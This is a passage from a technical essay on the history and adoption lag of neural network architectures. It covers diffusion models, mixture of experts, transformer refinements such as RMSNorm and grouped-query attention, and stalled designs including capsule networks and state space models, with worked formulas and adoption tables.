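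The dates for GANs are less certain than those for the other cases. The first working version is from 2014. The competitive result is from 2015, when features learned by Radford and colleagues' discriminator set a record for recognizing house numbers from 1,000 labeled examples. The test measured recognition because image generation had no generally accepted score then. By 2017 most of the striking new image generators used GANs, including Nvidia's system for photorealistic faces, so the end date is 2017, within a year or so.

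### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are almost as old as GANs. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2015) proposed adding noise to an image in many small steps until only noise was left, and training a network to reverse each step. The network could then produce new images by starting from pure noise. The method worked, but its images were clearly worse than those from the best GANs of the following years. A related method from Song and Ermon (2019) came closer, though it needed careful choices of noise levels and step sizes.

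The turning point was *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), in which Ho, Jain and Abbeel reduced training to a guessing task. The training program takes an image *x₀*, picks a random step *t*, and mixes in random noise *ε*:

*xₜ* = √*ᾱₜ* · *x₀* + √(1 − *ᾱₜ*) · *ε*,

where *ᾱₜ* falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. The network sees *xₜ* and *t* and has to guess *ε*. The loss is the squared error of the guess. If a pixel has the value 0.8, *ᾱₜ* is 0.25 and the noise is −1, the network sees 0.4 − 0.87 = −0.47 in that position and should answer −1. There is no opponent, so the target doesn't move as the network improves.

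In the theory behind the method, errors at different steps have different weights. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights, which shifted the emphasis toward the noisier, harder steps. This change alone improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The best comparable GAN they listed scored 3.26, so the method became competitive with GANs in 2020.

Hardware probably wasn't the main reason for the five-year wait, since the CIFAR-10 model trained in under 11 hours on a machine roughly equal to eight GPUs of the time. A simpler objective and a better network seem to have mattered more, and few people worked on the problem for most of those years.

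Diffusion models were slow to generate images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, estimated that one GPU would need about 20 hours to make 50,000 tiny images by diffusion, but less than a minute with a GAN. Their own method was 10 to 50 times faster than ordinary diffusion, though still far slower than a GAN. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, beat the strongest version of BigGAN on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, with an FID of 4.59 against 6.95. Their model still beat it with only 25 steps per image, scoring 5.44.

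In 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, Google presented Imagen, and a group of researchers and companies released Stable Diffusion. All three are diffusion models that generate images from written descriptions. Stable Diffusion could run on home computers because it worked on a compressed version of the image with 1/48 as many numbers. These three systems are the reason for the 2022 end date.

GANs may not have reached their limit when the field left them. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang et al., 2023) trained a GAN with a billion weights that generated an image from a text description in 0.13 seconds and scored slightly better on FID than an early version of Stable Diffusion, but hardly anyone switched back to GANs.

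### What the five cases share, and where they differ

| Architecture | First working version | First competitive result | Became standard | Years from first working version | Years from competitive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | 24 | 1 |
| LSTMs | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | 19 | 2 |
| GANs | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 | 3 | 2 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 | 2 |
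| Transformers | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 1 | 1 |

Once an architecture had a competitive result in its field, the field switched to it within about two years. The time before that result ranged from zero to 23 years. The switch looks fast partly because the sample includes only five architectures that succeeded, and because the dating rules exclude earlier successes such as check reading and handwriting contests. Still, it's hard to find a slow takeover among the five. Researchers moved quickly when they could see a clear win on a test they already cared about and reproduce it on chips they already owned.

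The LSTM cell, the residual connections in Google's translation system and the relocated normalization in transformers all repair training in the same way, by giving the gradient a path made of additions, along which it neither shrinks nor grows. ReLU similarly passes the gradient unchanged through each active unit.

Each design was delayed for a different reason. Convolutional networks needed faster chips and more labeled images, which no single lab could have supplied in 1995. LSTMs handled the vanishing gradient well from the start, but the computing power to use them on real text came later. Diffusion models mostly needed a better recipe, which a small team with ordinary equipment could have found sooner. The difficulty of training GANs was never resolved, but they became standard anyway because they produced the best images available.

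Speed only partly explains which architectures replaced others. Transformers beat LSTMs partly because they removed step-by-step computation from training, and latent reasoning would bring some of it back. But diffusion models beat GANs despite being far slower at generating images. People accepted the extra steps because the images were better and training was much less likely to fail.

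## Mixture of experts compared with smaller changes to language models

Mixture of experts is the sixth adopted architecture and the completed case most similar to latent reasoning. It let developers keep the transformer and change only how a token moves through it, but it caused problems in both training and running the model. Over the same years, developers made several much easier changes to the transformer. Comparing mixture of experts with those changes gives a rough idea of how much its difficulty delayed its adoption.

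### How a token reaches its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of the feedforward part of a transformer block. It holds several feedforward networks, the experts, and a small router. In the version that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe, the router multiplies the token's vector *x* by its own weights to get a score *hᵢ* for each expert. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

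*pᵢ* = exp(*hᵢ*) / Σ exp(*hⱼ*), summed over all experts *j*.

The layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities. Its output is the sum of *pᵢ* · *Eᵢ*(*x*) over those experts, where *Eᵢ*(*x*) is expert *i*'s output.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, the layer adds 0.64 times the output of expert 1 to 0.24 times the output of expert 2, and experts 3 and 4 are not run for this token. A developer can therefore add many experts with little extra computation per token, but the weights of all the experts must be kept in memory.

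An expert is either chosen or not, so the choice itself gives no gradient. The router learns because its probabilities also scale the experts' outputs. If more of expert 1's output would have reduced the error, gradient descent raises expert 1's score.

An earlier design made this harder. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues kept only the top *k* scores before computing probabilities. With *k* = 1, the remaining expert always gets a probability of 1, whatever its score, so the router can't learn from it. They concluded that each token needed at least two experts. Fedus and colleagues computed the probabilities first, so the chosen expert keeps its probability of 0.64 and the router gets a gradient. That let them send each token to a single expert, which was simpler and took less computation.

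### Why a few experts take all the tokens

At the start of training, one expert will be slightly better than the others by chance. The router sends it more tokens, so it gets more training and improves faster, and the router then sends it even more. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to end up sending every token to the same few experts. The rest then take up memory and contribute nothing.

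The imbalance also wastes hardware. In the Switch design, different chips hold different experts, and each expert has room for a fixed number of tokens:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor.

With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 20 tokens. If the router sends 50 tokens to the same expert, 30 of them pass to the next layer unchanged. A larger factor would let the expert process them all, but most experts would then reserve space and computation that they don't use.

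The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that the training program adds to the prediction error. Fedus and colleagues used

loss = *α* · *N* · Σ *fᵢ* · *Pᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, *Pᵢ* is the average probability the router gives expert *i*, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

With four experts and *α* = 0.01, if every share and every average probability is 0.25, the sum is 0.25 and the loss is 0.01. If expert 1 instead gets 75 percent of the tokens and expert 2 gets 25 percent, and the average probabilities for the four experts are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 and the loss doubles to 0.02. If expert 1 got every token with a probability of 1, the loss would be 0.04.

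The shares come from all-or-nothing choices, so only the probabilities carry a gradient. The gradient for each probability is *α* · *N* · *fᵢ*, which in the uneven example is 0.03 for expert 1, 0.01 for expert 2 and zero for the others. Training therefore pushes the busiest expert's probability down hardest.

This penalty doesn't measure how well the model predicts text, so if it is too strong, the router spreads tokens evenly even when one expert is better for them. Fedus and colleagues tried values of *α* from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the experts quickly without hurting the main objective. With that value, usually fewer than 1 percent of tokens skipped a layer.

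The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided most of this conflict in DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. Each expert has a bias, a number that the training program lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their outputs. Suppose a token scores 0.60 for expert A and 0.55 for expert B, and the router can choose only one. If A is overloaded and has a bias of −0.04, while B has a bias of +0.02, their scores become 0.56 and 0.57, so the router chooses B. The layer then weights B's output using the original 0.55.

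Because the bias isn't part of the loss, it doesn't pull the weights away from good predictions. DeepSeek kept a very small balancing loss to guard against extreme imbalance within a single text. The method still has a drawback, because it sends some tokens to an expert that the router ranked lower.

### From 1991 to the leading models

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* in 1991. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites it together with a 1994 version by Jordan and Jacobs that arranged experts in a hierarchy. In these early systems the mixture was the entire model. They saved no computation because every expert ran on every input and the router only blended their answers.

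Shazeer and colleagues achieved these savings in practice in January 2017. They put a layer with up to 4,096 experts between two LSTM layers and ran four experts per word. They tested the models on a standard set of about 829 million words of news text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The largest model's perplexity was 24 percent lower than the baseline's at equal computation.

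A bigger version is more comparable to the previous record holder. It used slightly less computation per word (143 million operations against 151 million) and trained for 47 hours on 32 GPUs, against 59 hours on the same number. It reached a perplexity of 28.0 after ten passes through the data. The older model reached 34.7 after ten passes and 30.6 after a hundred. Mixture-of-experts models also beat the best published translation results. These results easily satisfy the rule for a competitive date.

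In the five takeovers, a win like this led to a switch within about two years, but this one didn't, for several reasons. One was the hardware. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and they work efficiently only on large batches. If a router picks 4 of 256 experts for each of 1,024 tokens, the average expert receives only 16 tokens. Moving tokens between chips also takes time. Shazeer and colleagues found workarounds for all of these problems, but anyone else who wanted the benefit had to build them too.

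Timing probably hurt as well, because the transformer appeared five months later and the LSTM layers around the experts were soon out of date. In 2018 a software library added mixture-of-experts layers to transformers, but without language results. In 2020 Google's GShard used such layers to improve translation across 100 languages.

The Switch Transformer followed in January 2021. On the same 32 processor cores, a version with 64 experts matched Google's T5-Base model in a seventh of the training time, with the same computation per token. That comparison may favor the 64-expert version, since it has more weights and adding weights is an obvious way to improve a model. But it also reached T5-Large's quality 2.5 times faster, although T5-Large uses 3.5 times as much computation per token. A version with 1.6 trillion weights trained four times faster than T5-XXL, the largest T5.

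Training was sensitive to numerical precision and to the starting weights. A 32-expert model diverged when all its numbers were in a 16-bit format. Using 32 bits throughout fixed that but cut the speed from 1,390 to 1,160 examples per second. Using 32 bits only inside the router kept training stable at full speed. Shrinking the random starting weights to a tenth of their usual scale also helped a lot, because quality early in training otherwise varied widely from one run to the next.

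These fixes didn't work for every model. Switch-XXL, with 395 billion weights, was sometimes unstable, so Fedus and colleagues stopped training it before the planned million steps. The 1.6-trillion-weight model was stable but did far less computation per token, which suggests that the number of weights didn't cause the instability. Switch-XXL predicted text better than T5-XXL but scored lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with 87.5 against 89.3. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Switch-XXL had been trained on only about half as much text.

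Google's ST-MoE dealt with both problems in 2022. It added a penalty on large router scores, because rounding errors do more damage when the scores are large. The penalty for one token is the square of log Σ exp(*hⱼ*), where the *hⱼ* are the token's router scores. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 the penalty is about 6, and for scores ten times as large it is 400. The resulting model had 269 billion weights, trained stably, and set records on several language tasks, including SuperGLUE.

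By early 2022, the main training problems had published solutions, but most developers kept building dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The most likely reason, which Fedus and colleagues had already given, is that making dense models bigger was working extremely well, so there was little motive to try something more complicated. Serving was another obstacle, because without software built for the purpose, a mixture of experts could run 3 to 15 times slower than a dense model. *What Actually Works*, lambpetros's essay surveying production models up to late 2025, puts the realistic gain from a mixture of experts at two to three times the throughput of a dense model of similar quality.

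The switch was quick once it began. The French company Mistral described Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, in January 2024. DeepSeek-V3 followed that December with 256 experts per layer. Each token goes through eight of them plus one expert shared by all tokens, so about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights are active per token. According to Raschka (2025), DeepSeek-V3 became widely known only after DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on it in January 2025.

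Meta had used dense models up to the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, but in April 2025 it released Llama 4 as a mixture of experts. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, which Raschka describes as basically the DeepSeek-V3 design with more experts and fewer attention heads. In August OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models, which use fewer, larger experts.

A public dataset of 53 transformer language models, released between June 2017 and December 2025, shows the same pattern. None of its 20 models up to 2023 is a mixture of experts, compared with two of the 18 from 2024 and nine of the 15 from 2025. Raschka's gallery has 93 models dated from January to November 23, 2026, of which 71 are mixtures of experts. None of its dense models has more than 33 billion weights. The gallery's largest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 16 of 896 experts per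 token, plus two shared ones. Small models are often still dense, partly because dense models are easier to adapt and to run on different kinds of hardware.

That gives an end date of 2025, give or take about a year. The lag is 34 years from the first working version in 1991 and eight years from the first competitive result in 2017. If the essential idea is running only a few experts, both counts start in 2017. Starting from the Switch Transformer gives four years, but that ignores the clear win on a standard test in 2017.

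Closed models may have switched earlier. In 2025, xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Raschka calls a rare look at a real production system. The model was xAI's flagship in 2024 and is a mixture of eight large experts. If other closed labs were also using mixture of experts then, the end date would move to 2024 or earlier.

### Five easier changes

In the same period, developers replaced many smaller parts of the transformer. Five of these changes spread almost everywhere, and none was hard to train in the sense used for the class of 16.

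RMSNorm simplifies layer normalization. The older method subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their spread. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(*x*) = *x* / √(average of *xᵢ*²).

For the vector (1, 2, 3, 4), RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square, 2.74, which gives about (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46). It saves a little computation and seems to work just as well as layer normalization.

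In the feedforward part of the network, SwiGLU computes two sets of numbers from the same input and multiplies them together, so that one set gates the other, rather than applying a fixed function to each number. This needs three weight matrices instead of two, so developers usually make the hidden layer a third narrower to keep the number of weights the same.

The other three changes are to attention, in which each token compares a query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens and mixes in their value vectors. Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens, so positions 7 and 10 are related the same way as 107 and 110.

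Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several attention heads share keys and values. A transformer has many attention heads, and while writing text it normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each head. If 64 query heads share eight sets of keys and values, storing them takes an eighth of the memory. An older and more extreme version, multi-query attention, uses one set for all heads.

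FlashAttention leaves the architecture unchanged. It computes ordinary attention in small blocks that fit in a GPU's fastest memory, which avoids writing out a large table of comparisons between tokens.

The 53-model dataset shows when most of these changes became standard. The table dates this from the first model followed by a year in which more than half of the listed models used the change, provided that those models came from several developers. The dataset doesn't track FlashAttention consistently, so its end date comes from lambpetros.

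| Change | Published | Became standard | Lag in months | Lag with another defensible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | February 2023 | 40 | – |
| SwiGLU and similar gated units | February 2020 | February 2023 | 36 | 74, starting from gated units in earlier convolutional language models |
| Rotary position encoding | April 2021 | April 2022 | 12 | 22, ending with Meta's LLaMA |
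| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | July 2023 | 2 | 44, starting from multi-query attention |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | May 2024 | 24 | 9, ending with LLaMA |
| Mixture of experts | January 2021 | January 2025 | 48 | 96, starting from the 2017 result |

These figures are less precise than they look. The April 2022 date for rotary encoding rests on three models out of five. The mixture-of-experts date depends on how one counts near-duplicates. Llama 4 appears twice in the dataset, as does Trinity, a small model family from Arcee AI. Counting each family once leaves seven mixtures of experts out of 13 models in 2025, still a narrow majority.

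The dataset also has errors. It lists PaLM as using ordinary multi-head attention, while the PaLM paper describes multi-query attention. Correcting this doesn't change the date for grouped-query attention, but it shows that a leading model was sharing keys and values by April 2022, more than a year before the grouped version was named. The dataset also lists T5 under the older normalization method, although the T5 paper describes one that only rescales, which is effectively RMSNorm. This correction moves the first use of RMSNorm from December 2021 to October 2019, the same month as the RMSNorm paper.

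The dataset's entry for MiniMax M2 seems to describe an earlier MiniMax model, since it gives a date of January 2025 and a linear attention mechanism that M2 dropped. Qwen3 is listed as dense, although the family includes two mixture-of-experts models. Correcting that would move the date mixture of experts became standard one month earlier. Phi-4 is listed as using ordinary multi-head attention, but Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* places it in the grouped-query family. None of these corrections changes a lag by more than a month, but they show that the dataset is a rough guide to any single model.

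All five changes lasted. Of the 138 models in Raschka's count, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, 36 use a newer method that compresses keys and values, and only four use ordinary multi-head attention. *Transformer++*, a survey of design changes since GPT-2, uses a looser test, which requires that three strong open models from 2024 use the change. All five such models in its table have RMSNorm, rotary encoding and gated units, and four have grouped-query attention. Only two use mixture of experts, which the survey lists among the less established changes, noting that "LLaMA is still dense though". Llama 4 switched to mixture of experts within months.

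### Does the cost of integration set the lag?

Petros Lambropoulos, who writes as lambpetros, has proposed a rule for how long such changes take. It sorts them by how much existing software they disturb:

- 12 to 18 months if developers only have to edit the model's definition and train it again, as with grouped-query attention.
- 24 to 30 months if the change needs new low-level GPU code, as with FlashAttention.
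- 36 to 48 months if it also needs new systems for serving the model across many chips, as with mixture of experts.

The rule is plausible and testable. It would be false if a change that needs new GPU code became standard in under a year, or if a change to serving systems spread in a single round of retraining. But the rule has three levels and only one example for each, so it was bound to fit the cases it came from, and the other small changes are a fairer test.

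The rule predicts these adoption times poorly. RMSNorm and SwiGLU need only a few new lines in the model's definition, so they should have taken 12 to 18 months, but RMSNorm took 40 and SwiGLU took 36. Rotary encoding falls at the bottom of the predicted range or a little above the top, depending on which model counts as the turning point. Grouped-query attention, the rule's own example, took two months by the dating used here. Lambropoulos gets roughly 12 months by counting until it was dominant in 2024. Counting from multi-query attention, which uses the same basic idea, gives almost four years.

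FlashAttention could be a counterexample to the rule. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, nine months after the FlashAttention paper, and had trained it with code that used part of FlashAttention. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, included FlashAttention the following month. The essay's timeline dates PyTorch's adoption to January 2024, but that was the second version. It is hard to tell whether most developers had switched by early 2023, because model reports often don't mention it. Even for 2024, sources conflict about Gemma 2. Lambropoulos counts it among the models that relied on code like FlashAttention, while *Transformer++* lists it with plain attention.

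Mixture of experts matches the 36-month figure exactly if measured from the Switch Transformer to Mixtral. But Mixtral was one of only two mixtures of experts among the dataset's 18 models from 2024, so its release marks an early success rather than a new standard. If the endpoint is January 2025 instead, the interval is 48 months when measured from the Switch Transformer, which is the top of the range, and 96 months when measured from 2017, which is twice the maximum.

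The rule doesn't account for developers copying whole recipes. Of the dataset's five models from 2022, one used RMSNorm, one used gated units and two used rotary encoding. LLaMA combined all three in February 2023, and Meta shared its weights with researchers. Over the following year, all seven models in the dataset, including LLaMA, used all three. The changes had been easy to make for years, but their benefits were modest, and a developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run has little reason to replace a part that works. Once a respected model had the new parts, copying it was the cautious choice. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have played a similar role for mixture of experts, most clearly for Kimi K2.

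Developers adopted grouped-query attention faster, probably because it saves memory, and they were all running short of it. Their models were handling longer texts and many more users, and the stored keys and values were filling the space available.

So easy changes did not always spread quickly. Their median lag in the table is 24 months, while the lag for mixture of experts is 48 months counting from the Switch Transformer, or 96 counting from the first competitive result. On that basis, its difficulty delayed it by two to six years. Six cases support little more than this rough range, especially since all six succeeded and most proposed changes to the transformer never spread.

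## Architectures that stalled or survived only in part

Looking only at six successes makes new designs seem better than they are. A few research groups have tested long lists of proposed changes, all in the same way, without knowing which would last.

### Tests of many designs at once

The best-known study of this kind is Google's *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt 51 variants of the transformer in one codebase and trained each on about 34 billion tokens, almost always with the same settings. The baseline had 223 million weights, and all but a few variants had about as many weights or used about as much computation.

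Fifteen variants ended with a lower prediction error than the baseline's 1.838, but five of them improved on it by no more than 0.011. The ten clearer gains came from only five ideas. Three of these, gated units, RMSNorm and mixture of experts, later became standard. The fourth, mixture of softmaxes, blends several probability distributions over the next token, and it made training almost 40 percent slower. The fifth, product key memory, looks up a few entries in a large table of learned vectors, and in Google's code it ran at a fourteenth of the baseline's speed.

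That is a good record for a test from four years before mixture of experts became standard. But the winners may have had an advantage, because Google researchers had developed mixture-of-experts transformers in the same codebase. To check for mistakes in the code for the other variants, Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed the code was correct.

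Poor settings could also have hurt some designs. The team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer, and only two beat its first result. The best configuration cut the number of passes from 16 to 2 and closed about 60 percent of the gap to the baseline.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested 19 changes, most of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the baseline from three random starts to see how much scores vary by chance, and they corrected for testing 19 changes at once. Only two improvements remained statistically significant. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, added about one percentage point of accuracy at both 1.2 billion and 3 billion weights. HybridNorm, which moves one normalization step back to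 its position in the original transformer, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

Zhao and colleagues also found that prediction error can be misleading. One change to how attention computes its weights raised the error by only 2.4 percent but cut average accuracy on 12 tasks by 16 points. They trained every design with the same recipe, which puts designs that need a special procedure at a disadvantage.

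The ranking of architectures can also change with model size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion weights. The Evolved Transformer, found by automated search, beat the ordinary transformer on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes. At the next size up, it scored 70.5 to the ordinary transformer's 74.0. Performer, an early linear-attention model, improved its perplexity by 2.7 percent between the base and large sizes, compared with 8.4 percent for the ordinary transformer.

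The same study could have led a reader to dismiss mixture of experts, an architecture that later succeeded. Its largest mixture-of-experts model scored 75.2 on SuperGLUE, against 81.5 for the largest ordinary transformer, but Tay and colleagues warned in a footnote that they had scaled the mixture-of-experts model poorly.

A new architecture also has to beat an established one that may still have easy improvements left. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, searched more than ten thousand recurrent designs. The best of them beat both the LSTM and its simpler rival, the GRU, but only on some tasks. Simply adding 1 to the input of the LSTM's forget gate closed the gap between the LSTM and the GRU. The gate then starts out at about 0.73 instead of 0.5, so after ten steps a cell keeps about 4 percent of its old content instead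 of 0.1 percent.

Most of the changes in these studies were not especially hard to train, so the studies can't be used to estimate how often hard-to-train designs fail. They do show that a design is unlikely to succeed even without that difficulty.

### Capsule networks

A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and tilt. Predictions from the capsules in one layer determine the outputs of capsules in the next. Researchers hoped this would let a network recognize a face as two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right arrangement, from any angle.

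Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, gave the first full working version. Each lower capsule *i* multiplies its output by a learned matrix to produce a vote *ûᵢⱼ* for each higher capsule *j*. The network adds up the votes, weighted by shares *cᵢⱼ*, and squashes the total to a length below 1:

*sⱼ* = Σ *cᵢⱼ* · *ûᵢⱼ*, summed over *i*

*vⱼ* = (|*sⱼ*|² / (1 + |*sⱼ*|²)) · (*sⱼ* / |*sⱼ*|).

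A total of length 3 shrinks to 0.9, and one of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.2. The shares start equal. The network then compares each vote with the result *vⱼ*, increases the share of votes that agree with it, and repeats the calculation, usually for three rounds. If a capsule can send its output to two higher capsules and its agreement scores with them are 0.8 and −0.2, its shares change from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27.

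On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25 percent, against 0.39 percent for a convolutional network with four times as many weights. Neither network was trained on slightly rotated or stretched digits, but the capsule network classified 79 percent of them correctly, compared with 66 percent for the convolutional network.

Color photographs were harder for capsule networks. Seven of them together had an error rate of 10.6 percent on CIFAR-10, about the same as convolutional networks when researchers first tried them on that test. Sabour and colleagues remained hopeful and compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech around 2000, which were a better approach in principle but still needed many small insights.

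Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, report that the best capsule model reached 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while the best transformers and convolutional networks reached about 90 percent. They trained 121 capsule architectures and traced the poor scaling partly to vanishing gradients. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active by the fourth layer.

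The routing didn't work as intended either. In the middle layers of that design, an active capsule sent its output to much the same place whatever the image showed, so the network wasn't assembling objects from parts. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) likewise found that switching routing algorithms usually left the classifications unchanged. Faster chips alone would probably not have made capsules succeed, because their central mechanism wasn't working. Researchers still use them on small datasets, as in *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026).

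### Deep equilibrium models

An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers. A deep equilibrium model has one block, *f*, and looks for an output that the block no longer changes:

*z** = *f*(*z**, *x*),

where *x* is the input and *z** is the fixed point.

The simplest example is *f*(*z*, *x*) = *az* + *x*, with a fixed point at *x*/(1 − *a*). Every pass multiplies the remaining error by *a*. Reducing the error to below 1 percent of its starting value takes seven passes when *a* = 0.5 and 44 when *a* = 0.9. When *a* is above 1, the process never converges. Real models use faster solvers than plain repetition, but they face the same problem.

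The attraction is memory. An ordinary network has to store the output of every layer during training so that the training program can work backwards. At a fixed point, calculus gives the gradient directly, without the intermediate passes:

∂*z**/∂*θ* = (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ · ∂*f*/∂*θ*,

where *θ* stands for the weights, *J* is the Jacobian of the block with respect to *z*, and *I* is the identity matrix. In the simple example, the first factor is 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2 for *a* = 0.5 and 100 for *a* = 0.99. So a block that is slow to settle also produces large, unstable gradients.

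Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced these models in 2019. On a standard language test, the models matched or beat transformers of similar size and used up to 88 percent less memory. Two years later, the three researchers described the models as slow, brittle and potentially unstable. They added a penalty on the size of *J*, which made an image classifier run about as fast as a common convolutional network of similar accuracy.

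By then the advantage was small, because developers who were short of memory could discard some layer outputs and recompute them when needed, which takes extra time but works with any architecture. As of December 2026, no leading model is known to use the equilibrium method.

### Linear attention and state space models

Ordinary attention's store of keys and values grows with the text. Linear attention, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed for transformers in 2020, adds each token to a matrix of fixed size:

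*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *vₜkₜ*ᵀ, and *oₜ* = *Sₜqₜ*,

where *kₜ*, *vₜ* and *qₜ* are the token's key, value and query, and *oₜ* is the output. State space models started from control theory and arrived at a similar rule:

*hₜ* = *Ahₜ₋₁* + *Bxₜ*, and *yₜ* = *Chₜ*.

The matrix *A* determines how the state *hₜ* fades, *B* determines what enters it, and *C* determines what the model reads from it. Unlike an LSTM, the model applies no nonlinear function to the state between steps. Its state updates use only multiplication and addition, which can be regrouped so that a GPU can process a long text in parallel during training.

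S4, a state space model from 2021, did very well on tests with sequences of up to 16,000 items, but it needed carefully chosen starting values for its state matrix *A*. Mamba, from December 2023, lets the state update depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest, but this required custom GPU code. A Mamba model with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size on language tasks.

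Expectations for state space models rose quickly. Palazzolo's *Could State Space Models Kill Large Language Models?* called them perhaps the most promising challenger to transformers. Kim's *Foundation Model Architectures 2026* still dates the end of the transformer's seven-year monopoly to Mamba's release.

The weak point is recall. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the matrix *S* holds 16,384 numbers, while ordinary attention stores 25.6 million for a text of 100,000 tokens. To look up an old value, the model multiplies *S* by that value's key. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, this returns the value exactly. But at most 128 keys can be at right angles in 128 dimensions, so with more tokens the values start to mix. Gates and better update rules let the model discard what it no longer needs, but they don't help when a user asks about a detail that seemed unimportant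 50,000 tokens earlier.

Adding a few layers of ordinary attention fixes most of this. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models did worse than the ordinary transformer at copying and at looking up a number in a phone book. A hybrid with four attention layers out of 56 beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 released the same year, has one attention layer in every eight. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, has 36 linear-attention layers and 12 ordinary attention layers.

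MiniMax, by contrast, released a very large hybrid in January 2025, with seven linear attention layers for every ordinary one, but returned to ordinary attention throughout in its M2 model that October. The company said the hybrid had looked fine in small tests but showed weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. Tay and colleagues had found much the same pattern with Performer. The software for serving linear attention was also less mature. Other developers judged the trade-off differently, as Qwen3-Next and similar models show.

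As of December 2026, linear layers are an established option but not the norm. They appear in three of the 13 large models that Raschka's gallery lists for October and November.

### Text diffusion models

Image diffusion adds noise to pixels. Most text versions hide tokens instead. The training program picks a random fraction *t* between 0 and 1, hides about that share of the tokens, and asks the network to fill them in:

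loss = −(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | visible tokens), summed over the hidden tokens.

Here *p*(*xᵢ* | visible tokens) is the probability the network gives to the correct token *xᵢ*. Dividing by *t* stops heavily masked texts from dominating the total. To generate text, the model starts with a fully masked block and fills in several tokens at each step, which can take far fewer passes than generating one token at a time.

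Filling in several tokens at once causes errors because the model chooses each one independently. If "ice cream" and "hot chocolate" are equally likely on a menu, choosing both words in the same step gives "ice chocolate" or "hot cream" half the time. Taking more steps reduces these errors but slows generation.

Training a diffusion model also takes more computation. An ordinary language model learns from predicting every token in a text, while a diffusion model learns only from predicting the hidden ones and must handle every possible pattern of gaps. In 2023 Ishaan Gulrajani and Tatsunori Hashimoto estimated that their diffusion model needed 64 times as much computation as an ordinary one to reach the same quality. In 2024 Shen Nie and colleagues estimated a factor of about 16 for diffusion models that hide tokens.

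Working diffusion language models date from 2021, and in 2023 one called SEDD beat GPT-2 at similar sizes. GPT-2 was four years old by then, so SEDD counts as competitive only under the looser rule for stalled designs. LLaDA, from February 2025, was more convincing because it had 8 billion weights and roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on a range of tests. That May, Google DeepMind reported almost 1,500 tokens per second for an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion.

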